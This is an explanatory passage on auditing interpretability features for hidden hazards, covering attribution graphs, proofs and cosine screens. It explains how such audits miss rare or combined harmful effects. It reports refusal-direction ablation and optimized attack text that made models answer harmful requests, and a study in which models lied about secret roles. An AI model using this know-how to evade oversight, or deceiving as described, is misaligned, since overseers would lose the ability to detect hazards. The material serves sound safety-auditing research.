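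The auditor could avoid this by testing only prompts on which the feature fires, but the feature would probably still pass. About one in 2,000 such prompts from real use would lead to the hazardous output, so ablation would lower the hazard rate by only 0.05 percentage points, a tenth of a 0.5-point margin.

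## Can an auditor show that no path leads from the feature to a harmful output?

Tests of a model's output can miss a rare effect, as they did with feature 8141. An auditor could instead trace the feature's connections inside the model and try to show that none of them leads to the hazardous output. If this worked, it would rule out even rare harmful effects. The main tool for this is the attribution graph, which covers one prompt at a time.

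### How researchers build an attribution graph

In each layer of a language model, an MLP follows the attention heads and processes each token separately. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, which is easier to interpret. It is a relative of the sparse autoencoder, trained so that its features imitate the MLPs' outputs. Each feature reads the activation at one layer and can add to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. When a transcoder with 10 million features replaced the MLPs in an 18-layer research model, the model chose the same next token as before on half of the test prompts.

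To explain what the original model did, the researchers make a corrected copy for each prompt. At every layer and token, they add a fixed error term for whatever the features did not reproduce. They also freeze the attention patterns, which set how much each token draws on earlier ones. The copy then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, and the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model.

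The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate next tokens. An edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

Here a_s is the source's strength on this prompt, and w(s→t) is how much each unit of that strength adds to the target's input. A source that fires at strength 4 with w = 0.05 adds 0.2 to the target's input.

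Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers prune the graph. Ameisen and colleagues first estimate how much each node influences the output along every possible path. They take the absolute value of each edge, scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1, and put the results in a matrix M. The combined strength of all paths is

B = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

M covers direct edges, M² covers two-step paths, and so on. The researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80 percent of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98 percent of the remaining influence. They call these thresholds arbitrary. Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which adapts the method to a version of Gemma 3, uses a simpler rule that drops every edge below a fixed weight.

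### The argument for clearing a feature

Suppose the auditor builds a graph for a prompt on which feature 8141 fires. The feature comes from an ordinary sparse autoencoder, so the auditor adds its direction to the graph as an extra source. The pruned graph shows no path from the feature to the hazardous output. The auditor argues that feature 8141 cannot contribute to the hazard, because a feature can affect the output only through later computation and the graph maps this computation.

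To show that no path leads to a harmful output, an auditor needs a graph that contains every connection and a result that holds on other prompts. A missing path must also mean no influence, which is rarely true. The layers of a language model communicate through the residual stream, a running total that every layer reads from and adds to. An earlier feature has no effect on a later one only if the direction it writes is at exactly right angles to the direction the later one reads. A model with far more features than dimensions cannot keep all of these directions at right angles.

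Ameisen and colleagues examined the connections of 1,000 features over about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, a significant share joined features that never fired on the same token. The researchers call such weights interference. Most of these connections are probably harmless accidents, but they note that their sample may have missed the text on which some of them matter.

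In practice, then, "no path" means "little total influence", and the auditor has to measure that influence.

### A thousand paths below the threshold

Suppose feature 8141 fires at strength 1 and reaches the output through 1,000 intermediate features. Each path has a weight of 0.002, and the auditor removes every path below 0.01. None survives, but together they add

1,000 × 0.002 = 2

to the model's score for some next token. Suppose that the model is choosing between a token that starts the security check and one that skips it, and that without the feature the score for skipping is 1 point lower. The model then skips the check with a probability of about 27 percent. Adding 2 points raises the probability to about 73 percent. The pruned graph would show no connection between the feature and this change.

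Ranking nodes by total influence helps because the method adds up a feature's influence over all its paths before deciding whether to keep it. Feature 8141 would probably stay in the graph. But each of the 1,000 intermediate features could have so little influence that it falls into the fifth that pruning discards, leaving feature 8141 with no visible path to the output. The auditor should therefore use the influence score from the unpruned graph instead of looking for paths in the pruned one.

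Paths with opposite signs can also cancel. If 500 of the paths had a weight of +0.002 and 500 had a weight of −0.002, they would cancel on this prompt but add 1 point on another prompt where only the positive half was active. Ameisen and colleagues' score ignores signs, which is safer for an audit because the score would still rank the feature as influential.

Real graphs can leave much of a target's activity unexplained. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the method to image-generation models and compares the contributions in each graph with the target's actual activity. Even before pruning, the gap averaged 25 percent of that activity in one model and 61 percent in another. The larger figure is partly an artifact, because many targets in that model were so weakly active that a tiny gap was a large fraction of their activity. Excluding those targets, the model's median gap was 26.5 percent.

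### Harm that needs two features

Small paths at least add up in a predictable way. Features can also combine so that neither has any effect alone. Let f be the strength of feature 8141 and g the strength of a feature that fires on deployment tasks, and suppose that

harm = max(0, f + g − 1.5)

| f | g | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Because a graph contains only active features, a graph for a parish register would include f and a graph for an ordinary deployment script would include g, but neither would include a harm node. Both graphs would be correct, and an auditor who studied them would not find the path to harm, which appears only on a prompt that activates both f and g.

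Steering might reveal the harm in this example, since setting f to 2 gives a harm of 0.5 even without g. Steering f alone would fail if the harm were f × g, which is zero whenever g is zero. Language models compute products like this, because an attention head multiplies the information it moves by a weight that depends on other features.

Removing parts one at a time can also make irrelevant parts look essential. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that are each 0 or 1. Three parts of a circuit carry x₂, x₁ and x₁, and the circuit combines them with exclusive or (XOR). The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the output is x₂. Removing either copy of x₁ breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves the output unchanged.

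The dictionary containing feature 8141 has too many pairs of features for an auditor to test, let alone its 47 trillion triples. A bound on g would work better. If the auditor could prove that g never exceeds 0.4 and f never exceeds 1, then f + g could never reach 1.5, and this harm would be impossible on any prompt.

### From one prompt to all prompts

An edge weight depends on how strongly the source fires and on the frozen attention patterns. Both change with the prompt, so a set of graphs covers only a sample of prompts. If the auditor builds graphs for 1,000 randomly chosen firings of feature 8141 and finds little influence on the hazardous output in any of them, up to 0.3 percent of firings could still have a large influence, by the rule of three at 95 percent confidence.

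Reading that many attribution graphs is also a lot of work, since a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a method for grouping and labeling the nodes with language models. Its main test used 15 reference graphs for one model. The grouping ignores where features sit in the prompt and how influence flows between them. Automation like this could let an auditor examine more prompts, but it can't identify relevant prompts that nobody thought to include.

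Ameisen and colleagues also studied weights that do not depend on the prompt. For a source i and a target j, the raw weight V measures how strongly i's output points in the direction that j reads. Interference makes many raw weights misleading, so the researchers rescale them by how often the two features fire together:

adjusted weight = V × (average of a_i × a_j) ÷ (average of a_j)

This adjustment makes the connections easier to interpret, but an auditor who ranked them by adjusted weight could put a rare but dangerous one near the bottom. Suppose the target fires on one token in 100,000 and coincides with feature 8141 on one token in 200 million, always at strength 1. The adjusted weight is then 2,000 times smaller than V.

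### What the graph leaves out

The graph omits some of the model's computation even on the prompt it describes. Error terms stand in for the missing computation, and they have outgoing edges but no incoming ones because the researchers add them as fixed numbers. In the original model, however, the missing computation depends on earlier features. If feature 8141 acts through something the transcoder failed to learn, the graph will show an error term influencing the output but no edge from the feature to that error term.

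Error terms can dominate a graph. Ameisen and colleagues gave Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku a request, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, for password-stealing software. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. This did not surprise them, because the text was unlike the transcoder's usual training data. Attackers often write unusual text on purpose, so this weakness affects the prompts an auditor most wants to understand.

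Freezing attention also removes from the graph any path in which a feature changes where the model attends. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. Their graph linked the answer "B" to a feature active on the correct option, but it did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because that step depended on where the model attended. Similarly, if feature 8141 drew the model's attention away from a line in the change log, the graph would contain no edge for that effect.

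The graph also omits features that did not fire, so it can miss harm that a feature causes by keeping another from firing. Feature 8141, for example, could suppress a feature that would otherwise prompt the model to write the security check.

Ameisen and colleagues met this problem when they studied why models make up facts. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for "can't answer" that familiar names switch off. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with ones about an invented "Michael Batkin". An auditor could compare two deployment tasks in the same way, one with the change log in order and one with it out of order, but would first have to suspect that the order mattered.

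Finally, the graph describes the corrected copy, which may not respond to changes as the original does. For 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graph and measured the effect on later features in the original model. The rank correlation between the predicted influence and the measured effect was 0.72. In *DifFRACT*, the corresponding median correlations for the two image models were 0.64 and 0.57. Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes in the copy and the original. The effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Many layers separate a middle-layer feature, such as 8141, from the output.

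These correlations are high enough for a graph to help find things to test, but too low for an auditor to treat a small predicted influence as proof of a small effect.

### Testing everything outside the explanation

Researchers have also tried to test whole explanations, including the claim that everything left out is irrelevant. In 2022, *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, proposed testing them by swapping activations between inputs. A researcher first states which parts of a model matter and what information each one carries. If a part supposedly records only whether the first number in the input is above 3, its activation on an input starting with 5 should be interchangeable with its activation on one starting with 8. If a part supposedly doesn't matter, its activation should be replaceable with its activation on any other input. The researcher makes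 as many swaps as the explanation allows, all at once, and checks whether the model performs as well as before.

Swapping everything at once helps an audit because it can reveal small paths and combinations that separate tests miss. The researchers tried the method on a small model that checks whether parentheses balance and on a two-layer model without MLPs. They describe it as defeasible reasoning, meaning later evidence can overturn a conclusion, and say it can't eliminate every wrong explanation.

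The test adds little to ablation for a rare feature. To test the claim that feature 8141 is irrelevant, the auditor would replace its strength with its strength on a randomly chosen token. That strength is zero 99,999 times in 100,000, so the swap is nearly the same as ablation. Like the sampling methods, the test covers only the kinds of input it includes.

More recent work avoids transcoders and their errors by tracing neurons directly. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs. When they fixed all but about 200 MLP neurons at their average values, the model preferred the right verb almost as strongly as before. Fixing only those 200 removed nearly all of that preference.

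The connections were harder to reduce. With about 100,000 edges, the circuit reproduced just over 80 percent of the preference. In a separate study of questions about state capitals, the researchers kept neurons that contributed at least 0.5 percent of the total score for the likeliest next tokens. For one question about Texas, this left 257 neurons. This cutoff has the same weakness as the one in the toy example, because 250 neurons contributing 0.4 percent each would account for the entire score but would all be excluded.

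These results show that a small circuit can account for a behavior on average in a fairly large model, but they don't establish a limit on what the other neurons might do on an unusual input. The circuit for choosing verbs also doesn't cover deployment scripts, so the auditor would need another circuit for those.

### Proofs for very small models

A proof can cover every input, including untested ones. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny language models to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one layer, one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 weights. With only 16.8 million possible inputs, the researchers could run them all and compare the true accuracy with the accuracy that shorter proofs guarantee.

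The shorter proofs rely on understanding how the models work. A model gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copies what it attends to. Gross and colleagues proved that if such a model is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the longer list of sequences built from them. This reduced the computation by a factor of about 4 million. Even shorter proofs use simplified versions of the model's matrices and assume the worst possible value for whatever the simplification omits.

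| Proof | Computation (operations) | Accuracy proved | Wrong answers still possible among 16.8 million inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% | 13,000 |
| Check only the simple sequences | 34 million | 95.3% | 790,000 |
| A shorter proof | 2 million | 70.2% | 5 million |
| One of the loosest useful proofs | 2 million | 28.3% | 12 million |

These figures are averages over the 151 models. If every wrong answer were a hazardous output, the true hazard rate would be 0.08 percent, but the 34-million-operation proof would rule out only rates above 4.7 percent, nearly 60 times as high. Some other short proofs guaranteed almost nothing.

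The bounds loosen because worst-case errors accumulate. In the toy example of 1,000 paths, if each path had a weight of 0.002 and a random sign, the total would typically be about 0.06, but a proof that uses only the size of each weight has to allow for a total of 2. Gross and colleagues had this problem when they simplified several matrices separately. The actual error in the combined result was small, but the proved limit on it was orders of magnitude larger, which made the accuracy bound useless. They suspect that often no short explanation exists for why such errors cancel in practice.

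*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations, because a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound. An auditor could use them this way, but a proof about feature 8141 would also need a formal definition of the hazardous output. "A program that accepts commands without checking who sent them" is much harder to define than "the largest of four numbers."

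### Toward worst-case guarantees

Hadad and colleagues came closer to the kind of clearance an auditor needs, though only for small image classifiers. They used software that can prove limits on a network's output over a continuous range of inputs, and searched for a circuit that can stand in for the whole network. One of their guarantees is that the circuit's output stays within a set tolerance of the network's when everything outside the circuit takes any combination of values it could have on nearby inputs.

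If a feature lies outside such a circuit, the proof covers its small paths and its combinations with other excluded parts. Circuits found by fixing the excluded parts at zero or at their averages met this standard only 33 to 63 percent of the time, depending on the dataset. The certified circuits met it every time and were about the same size. Finding a certified circuit took 3 to 90 minutes on average, compared with less than a second for the ordinary method.

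A related guarantee covers small changes to the image itself. Circuits that agreed with the network on sampled images kept agreeing throughout the surrounding range in only 9.5 to 46.5 percent of cases, compared with 100 percent for certified circuits. But the guarantee applies only close to the chosen images. A timetable and a deployment script differ by much more than a small change, so even a similar proof for a language model on one would not cover the other. Hadad and colleagues also acknowledge that current verification software can't handle state-of-the-art models.

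In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) want a guarantee that would work at larger scale and would ensure that changes confined to the parts an explanation ignores cannot alter a chosen measurement by more than a stated amount. For feature 8141, the measurement could be the hazard rate and the stated amount the auditor's margin. They propose borrowing from renormalization, techniques physicists use to describe a system at a coarse scale while controlling the effect of the details they leave out. Their paper is a research plan, and they expect rigorous versions to work first in toy models and under restricted conditions.

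## Is a feature safe if it resembles no known hazard direction?

An auditor who can't trace every path from a feature can instead compare the feature's direction with hazard directions, which are directions that researchers have already linked to a dangerous concept or behavior. This check takes much less work. The auditor of feature 8141 compared it with 40 hazard directions and found no close match.

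### How the screen works

The auditor first needs hazard directions from the same layer as the dictionary. The usual method, as Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) describe it in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, is to run the model on harmful and harmless requests, average the activations for each group, and subtract:

h = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

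Researchers also train a linear classifier, called a probe, to tell two groups of activations apart, and use its weights as the direction. Alternatively, they use the direction of a dictionary feature whose label describes a hazard.

The auditor then computes the cosine similarity between each hazard direction h and each feature direction d, and flags the features above a threshold for closer testing:

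cos(h, d) = (h · d) ÷ (‖h‖ ‖d‖)

With 40 hazard directions and 65,536 features, this takes about 2.6 million cosines, which a computer can calculate in seconds.

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a screen like this to find the features behind refusals in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. In each layer, they kept the ten features closest to a refusal direction by cosine similarity. They then estimated how much each feature affected the start of the model's answer, and kept the 20 with the largest effects. Reversing the sign of those features' activity made the models answer harmful requests. When the team selected features by cosine similarity alone, the method still worked in Llama but failed in Gemma. They suspect that cosine similarity favored features near the layer where they had measured the refusal direction.

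### What counts as a high cosine?

Two unrelated directions rarely have a cosine of exactly zero, so the threshold has to allow for chance. Suppose one direction lies along the first axis of a space with n dimensions. Its cosine with a random direction of length 1 is the random direction's first coordinate. The squares of the random direction's n coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n, and the cosine is typically about 1/√n in size. If the model's activations have 4,096 dimensions, this is 1/64, or about 0.016.

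A common cutoff for a single comparison is two standard deviations, here 0.031, but this is far too low for a whole dictionary. About 1,500 of 65,536 random directions would exceed it when compared with one hazard direction, and with 40 hazard directions the auditor would flag about 60 percent of the dictionary. The largest of N chance cosines in n dimensions is slightly below √(2 ln N ÷ n), which is about 0.07 for one hazard direction and about 0.08 for all 40.

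The threshold of 0.1 is just above this level, so a random direction would almost always pass the screen. Feature 8141's result shows that it resembles the 40 hazards about as little as a random direction does.

This baseline is too low because real activations do not spread evenly in all directions. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports that two random text activations from the middle layers of UniAR, a model that handles text and images, have an average cosine of 0.75. Evenly spread directions in the same space would typically have cosines of about 0.016. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026), a paper on measuring bias in word representations, explains that the directions with the most variation dominate the cosine, so vectors can look more similar than their meanings are.

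Computing a hazard direction by subtracting one average activation from another removes much of what all activations share, but the result may still lie mostly along the directions in which activations vary most, and so may many features. If a hazard direction and the features all lie within 100 of the 4,096 dimensions, the typical chance cosine is 0.1, about one feature in six exceeds the auditor's threshold by chance, and the largest chance value in the dictionary is about 0.4. A threshold that suits one model may not suit another, because models differ in how unevenly their activations vary. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) reports a measure of unevenness that ranged from 0.491 to 0.997 across twelve models.

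The auditor can instead measure how closely a feature would match a hazard direction by chance in the model under audit. *SteerCheck* (2026) compares a direction with three sets of random ones. The first set is uniformly random and matches the original only in length. The second stays within the eight dimensions along which the activations vary most. *SteerCheck* builds the third by taking the differences between paired prompts, flipping the sign of each at random, and averaging the results. This keeps the same prompts and geometry but tries to remove the consistent link to the hazard. An auditor could compute a feature's cosine with a thousand of these flipped directions and flag the feature if its cosine with the real hazard direction is higher than nearly all of them. The flipped directions may still partly align with the real one, in which case the test would flag too few features.

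*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses a similar correction when comparing matrices. It scales random matrices by the variation in the model's data, because unrelated matrices overlap more when the data is uneven.

The auditor should also screen by the absolute value of the cosine, because a negative cosine can indicate a hazard too. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports a persona direction whose cosine with the refusal direction was −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model, while random directions stayed within 0.05 of zero. The persona direction worked against refusal, so an auditor should worry about it, but a screen that flagged only positive cosines would have passed it.

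### Hazards that are not on the list

A screen can find only resemblances to hazards that someone has already identified. Feature 8141, whose content is harmless, would pass even if the list of known hazards included every dangerous concept.

The auditor could add a direction for the declared hazard by contrasting activations from programs that check who is sending commands with activations from programs that don't. But feature 8141 represents the order of two dates, and only later layers turn this into a missing check. A feature need not point in the same direction as its effects in later layers.

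Many different directions can also produce the same known behavior. A 2024 experiment on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small model whose activations have 2,048 numbers, started from a steering vector that made the model answer ordinary requests in code. The researchers trained a second vector to produce the same activations eight layers later while staying at a right angle to the first. They kept adding vectors, each at right angles to all the earlier ones, until they had 1,558. Roughly the first 800 still produced code. When the prompt asked how to build a bomb, the model wrote a Python class called "Bomb". With vectors after about the thousandth, the model mostly either refused or gave ordinary answers to requests it should have refused.

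If the original vector had been on a hazard list, all of the others would have had a cosine of zero with it. One explanation is that each vector contains a little of a single "true" code direction. The squared cosines between one direction and a set of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. If 800 perpendicular vectors share the code direction equally, each has a cosine with it of at most 1/√800, or about 0.035, which is close to the chance level. But the vectors were about 20 units long, so each could still give a push of 0.7 along the code direction. The original was 7 units long and would need a cosine of 0.1 to give the same push.

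Two further results fit this explanation. The perpendicular vectors stopped producing code when the researchers shortened them to 7 units. The average of several vectors, which is much shorter than any one of them, often failed too, but it worked after the researchers scaled it up. The explanation is uncertain because steering this strong may have disrupted the model.

A feature pushes the activation along a hazard direction by its strength multiplied by its cosine with that direction. A feature with a cosine of 0.05 and a strength of 40 pushes it by 2 units, as much as a perfectly aligned feature does at strength 2. The cosine alone doesn't account for strength, so an auditor should also multiply each cosine by the highest strength at which the feature has fired.

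*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) gives a more general reason to expect many equivalent directions. For small changes, adding a vector v to the activation changes the output by approximately Jv, where J is a matrix that depends on the later layers. If Jv₀ = 0 for some vector v₀, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect on the output, even if they point in very different directions. For example, if v is 1 unit long and v₀ is 10 units long and perpendicular to v, the cosine between v and v + v₀ is 1/√101, or about 0.1.

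Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments are less convincing than their algebra. For each of five traits, such as politeness, in two models, they computed one steering vector from average differences and another from the direction of greatest variation. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, yet their measured effects were about the same. The effects would also match if neither vector had much effect, which may be the simplest explanation for the pair with a cosine of −0.54.

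### Refusal, from one direction to many

Researchers have studied the geometry of refusal more than that of any other safety behavior. An auditor has reason to include refusal in a screen, because a feature that suppresses it can make a model answer harmful requests. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controls whether a model refuses. Removing it made models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

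Wollschläger and colleagues then used gradient-based training to look for other directions with the same two effects. In every model they tested, they found cones of up to five dimensions in which refusal depends on every direction. A cone is the set of all weighted sums of a few perpendicular directions, with no negative weights. An auditor who listed only one of those perpendicular directions would find that each of the others has a cosine similarity of zero with it.

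Perpendicular directions can still affect each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed a refusal direction perpendicular to the standard one, the standard direction also became weaker in later layers. They therefore searched for directions that did not affect each other in this way, and found several. Removing more of them at once made Gemma 2 2B answer more harmful requests, and removing four or more worked better than removing the standard direction. They also optimized attack text to suppress one of these directions, and it got the model to comply 36 percent of the time. They caution that they cannot rule out other regions that control refusal.

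Refusals for different reasons also have different directions. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories, including hate speech, requests for professional advice, and questions with missing information. The cosines between them were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. Steering along any of them raised the refusal rate by a similar amount but changed the wording of the refusals. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated refusals of harmful requests, but the model still refused 30 to 50 percent of requests in several other categories. A core of the dictionary features they examined fired across many categories, while others were specific to one kind of refusal.

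The direction found can depend as much on the method as on the kind of refusal. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studied how Qwen3-1.7B refuses questions it can't answer, which may not work the same way as refusing harmful requests. A probe, a dictionary feature and a directly optimized vector gave directions 50 to 81 degrees apart. Pushing hard enough along any of them made the model open its answer with words such as "As of", which it normally uses to begin a refusal, but only about a third of those answers became refusals.

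Dictionary feature 2191 changed the first word to a refusal opening in all 30 test cases, with about half the push that the probe direction needed. Yet its cosine similarity with two versions of the probe direction was only 0.16 and 0.25. The largest value expected by chance among 32,768 features in 2,048 dimensions is about 0.09, so a screen calibrated to that chance level would have flagged the feature, but one with a threshold of 0.3 would have missed it.

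The prompts used to find hazard directions can also cover too few cases. *Minionese* (2026) examines refusal in many languages, using a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests. In three models, that separation nearly vanished for the paper's lowest tier of languages. The researchers attribute this to the models failing to represent the requests as harmful at all, in which case a better refusal direction would not help. A list of hazard directions from English prompts therefore gives little assurance about those languages.

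### Labeled features that did not fire

A hazard direction taken from a labeled feature is only as reliable as its label. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested features labeled for deception by getting models to lie in an adapted party game with secret roles. They told each model that it was the hidden leader of one faction, that it would win if the others elected it, and that lying was against the rules but would probably go unpunished. Other players then asked which side it was on. All 38 models lied at least once, though some played only a few games, and Grok 3 lied in only 2 of 10.

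The researchers then examined labeled features in a public dictionary for a Gemma model. Features labeled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive in most of the lies. Of the features expected to fire, only one, labeled for secrecy, did so reliably.

Researchers steered Llama 3.3 70B with more than 100 hand-picked features related to deception, identity and concealment, turning each fully down and fully up. The model kept lying about its role, though steering a feature for bananas did control whether it mentioned them. Suppressing three features at once occasionally stopped the lying but made the answers badly incoherent. Turning up a feature labeled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" made the model confess in the style of a public apology. A list of hazard directions chosen by label would have left that feature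 out.

The prompt told the models to play ruthlessly, so their lies were part of a game. A feature for betrayal might reasonably respond to stories about betrayal and not to a bluff. But an auditor who uses that label to mean lying in general needs the feature to respond to both.

Unlabeled features did better in the study's other experiment. DeLeeuw and colleagues gave a Llama model 149 prompts that offered a chance to trade on inside information, and compared the features active when it traded with those active when it refused. Plots of overall feature activity separated the two groups, even in a dictionary without labels. In a second, labeled dictionary, the features that differed most had labels such as "quantity fields in structured data" and "securities market regulation". The prompts differed in wording, so the pattern may partly reflect the request and not the decision to break the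 rules.

### Searching for safety features systematically

An auditor can build a longer list by searching the dictionary for hazard features instead of starting from labels. Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Safe-SAIL* for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in four areas: pornography, politics, violence and terror. They had a language model rewrite each query about a sensitive concept to remove the concept while changing as little else as possible, which gave them 10,000 pairs. They kept a feature if it fired on enough of the original queries and seldom on the rewritten ones, then had a language model label it. This produced 1,758 safety features from five layers.

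The number of features found depended heavily on the dictionary. The table shows dictionaries for one layer's MLP output that differ in how many features may fire at once.

| Features allowed to fire at once | Reconstruction error | Safety features found |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0 |

The dictionary that reproduced the activations most accurately had no safety features. Weng and colleagues suggest that safety topics make up a small part of what the model represents, and that dictionaries with more active features use less of their capacity for them. All the dictionaries were trained on the same model, so finding no hazard features in one of them is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the hazard. An auditor who chose a dictionary for its low reconstruction error could end up with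 an empty list of hazard features.

Weng and colleagues' search also covers only the topics in its queries. It would not flag feature 8141, because none of the four areas involves insecure programs and rewriting a query to remove a violent phrase would not change the order of its dates.

### What a flag and a pass are worth

In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) provide data on how well cosine similarity predicts a causal effect. They searched Pythia-160M, a small open model, for cases where an existing feature and one added by the next MLP together seemed to predict a third feature. They found 262,735 candidates and ablated the added feature in each, counting the effect as strong if the third feature's strength changed by at least two standard deviations.

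| Cosine between the added feature and the third feature | Cases | Share with a strong effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or higher | 3,211 | 70.2% |
| Below 0.7 | 259,524 | 13.8% |
| All cases | 262,735 | 14.5% |

A flag therefore raised the probability of a strong effect from 14.5 to about 70 percent, while a pass lowered it only to 13.8 percent. Also checking the existing feature's cosine did not help much. In 88 percent of the cases with a strong effect, neither feature had a cosine of 0.7 or higher with the third, and a threshold of 0.4 still missed 62 percent of these cases.

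The screen did better in Gemma-3-4B, where the same thresholds missed 54 and 19 percent, but Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked candidates in that model. Both experiments measured effects on another feature one layer later, so they don't show how often a screen would miss harmful outputs.

A flag can also be wrong. In Kazei's study, a feature for apologetic language was among the 20 closest to the refusal direction and fired on 97 percent of refusals. Steering with it never made the model begin with an apology, even at strengths where feature 2191 always produced a refusal opening. A flagged feature could also never fire when its concept is present. The auditor should therefore treat a flag as a reason to steer and ablate the feature on prompts related to the hazard it resembles, as Yeo and colleagues did to make their screen work.

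For feature 8141, the auditor can report the 40 hazards, how researchers derived each direction, and the chance baseline for this model. A reader could then see which hazards the list omits, but passing the test is only weak evidence that the feature is safe.

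## How do malware analysis and drug testing justify a finding of no harm?

An auditor with only weak evidence about a feature still has to decide whether to clear it. Antivirus companies and drug makers face similar decisions about unfamiliar files and molecules, and they can rarely prove that one is harmless. Both fields have rules for when a clean result is enough to act on, and those rules have sometimes failed.

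### Why no program can detect every virus

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, treats a virus as a program that modifies other programs to include a possibly altered copy of itself. He argues by contradiction that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program is a virus.

1. Suppose a perfect detector D exists. Given any program, it correctly answers "virus" or "not a virus".
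2. Write a new program, CV, that contains D and runs it on CV itself.
3. If D answers "virus", CV does nothing harmful. If D answers "not a virus", CV infects another program.
4. In the first case CV never infects anything, so D was wrong to call it a virus. In the second case CV is a virus, so D was wrong again.

Since D gives a wrong answer either way, a perfect detector can't exist. Computer scientists therefore call virus detection undecidable. In *Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis*, Selçuk, Orhan and Batur point out a small gap in this argument, which fails if D is itself a virus. Cohen later gave a more formal proof that a perfect detector would also solve the halting problem (deciding for every program whether it eventually stops), which is known to be impossible. Chess and White then showed that, in theory, some viruses have no error-free detector even when researchers have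 a sample and understand it completely.

Detecting viruses by their behavior has the same limit. Cohen's example is a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable software. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself fits his definition of a virus, although this is normal for a compiler. Whether a particular use is an attack depends on the input, so the detector would have to classify the input, which is the original problem again.

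The theorem rules out a detector that gives a correct yes-or-no verdict on every program. It is still possible to prove that one particular program is clean, or to build a detector that sometimes returns "don't know". Cohen noted that any particular virus can be detected, and that any particular detection scheme can be evaded. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) concludes that the practical response is to redefine the problem and look for methods that work well without being perfect.

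The theorem also doesn't apply directly to feature 8141. Cohen's argument concerns programs with no limit on how long they run or how much memory they use. A fixed language model that reads prompts of limited length has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle an auditor could try them all. Selçuk and colleagues explain that malware detection also becomes decidable when program length, time or memory is limited. But several of these limited versions are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

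Checking every prompt is far from feasible for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,699 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. The auditor's question could also become undecidable again if the model can run programs and store files without limit, because it would then be about the whole system and not only the network.

### What each kind of analysis can clear

The oldest detection method is signature matching, which compares a file with patterns taken from known malware (software written to do harm). Cohen describes a virus whose first line is always 1234567. A program can stop it by refusing to run any file that begins with that line, but an attacker who knows about this check can change the line. A clean result therefore shows only that the file contains none of the listed patterns, just as passing a cosine screen shows only that a feature doesn't resemble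 the listed hazard directions.

Code analysis examines a program without running it and can look for what the instructions do instead of their exact form. Selçuk and colleagues describe a tool by Christodorescu and colleagues that searches for templates of malicious behavior, such as sending mass email. In a test on three families of email worms, it detected all 14 variants of two families but missed the third because of a limitation in the prototype. For each template, the tool returns "yes" or "don't know" but never "no", because a program could contain the behavior in a form the tool doesn't recognize. Malware can also store its harmful part as encrypted data and decrypt it only when it runs, which leaves little for code analysis to find.

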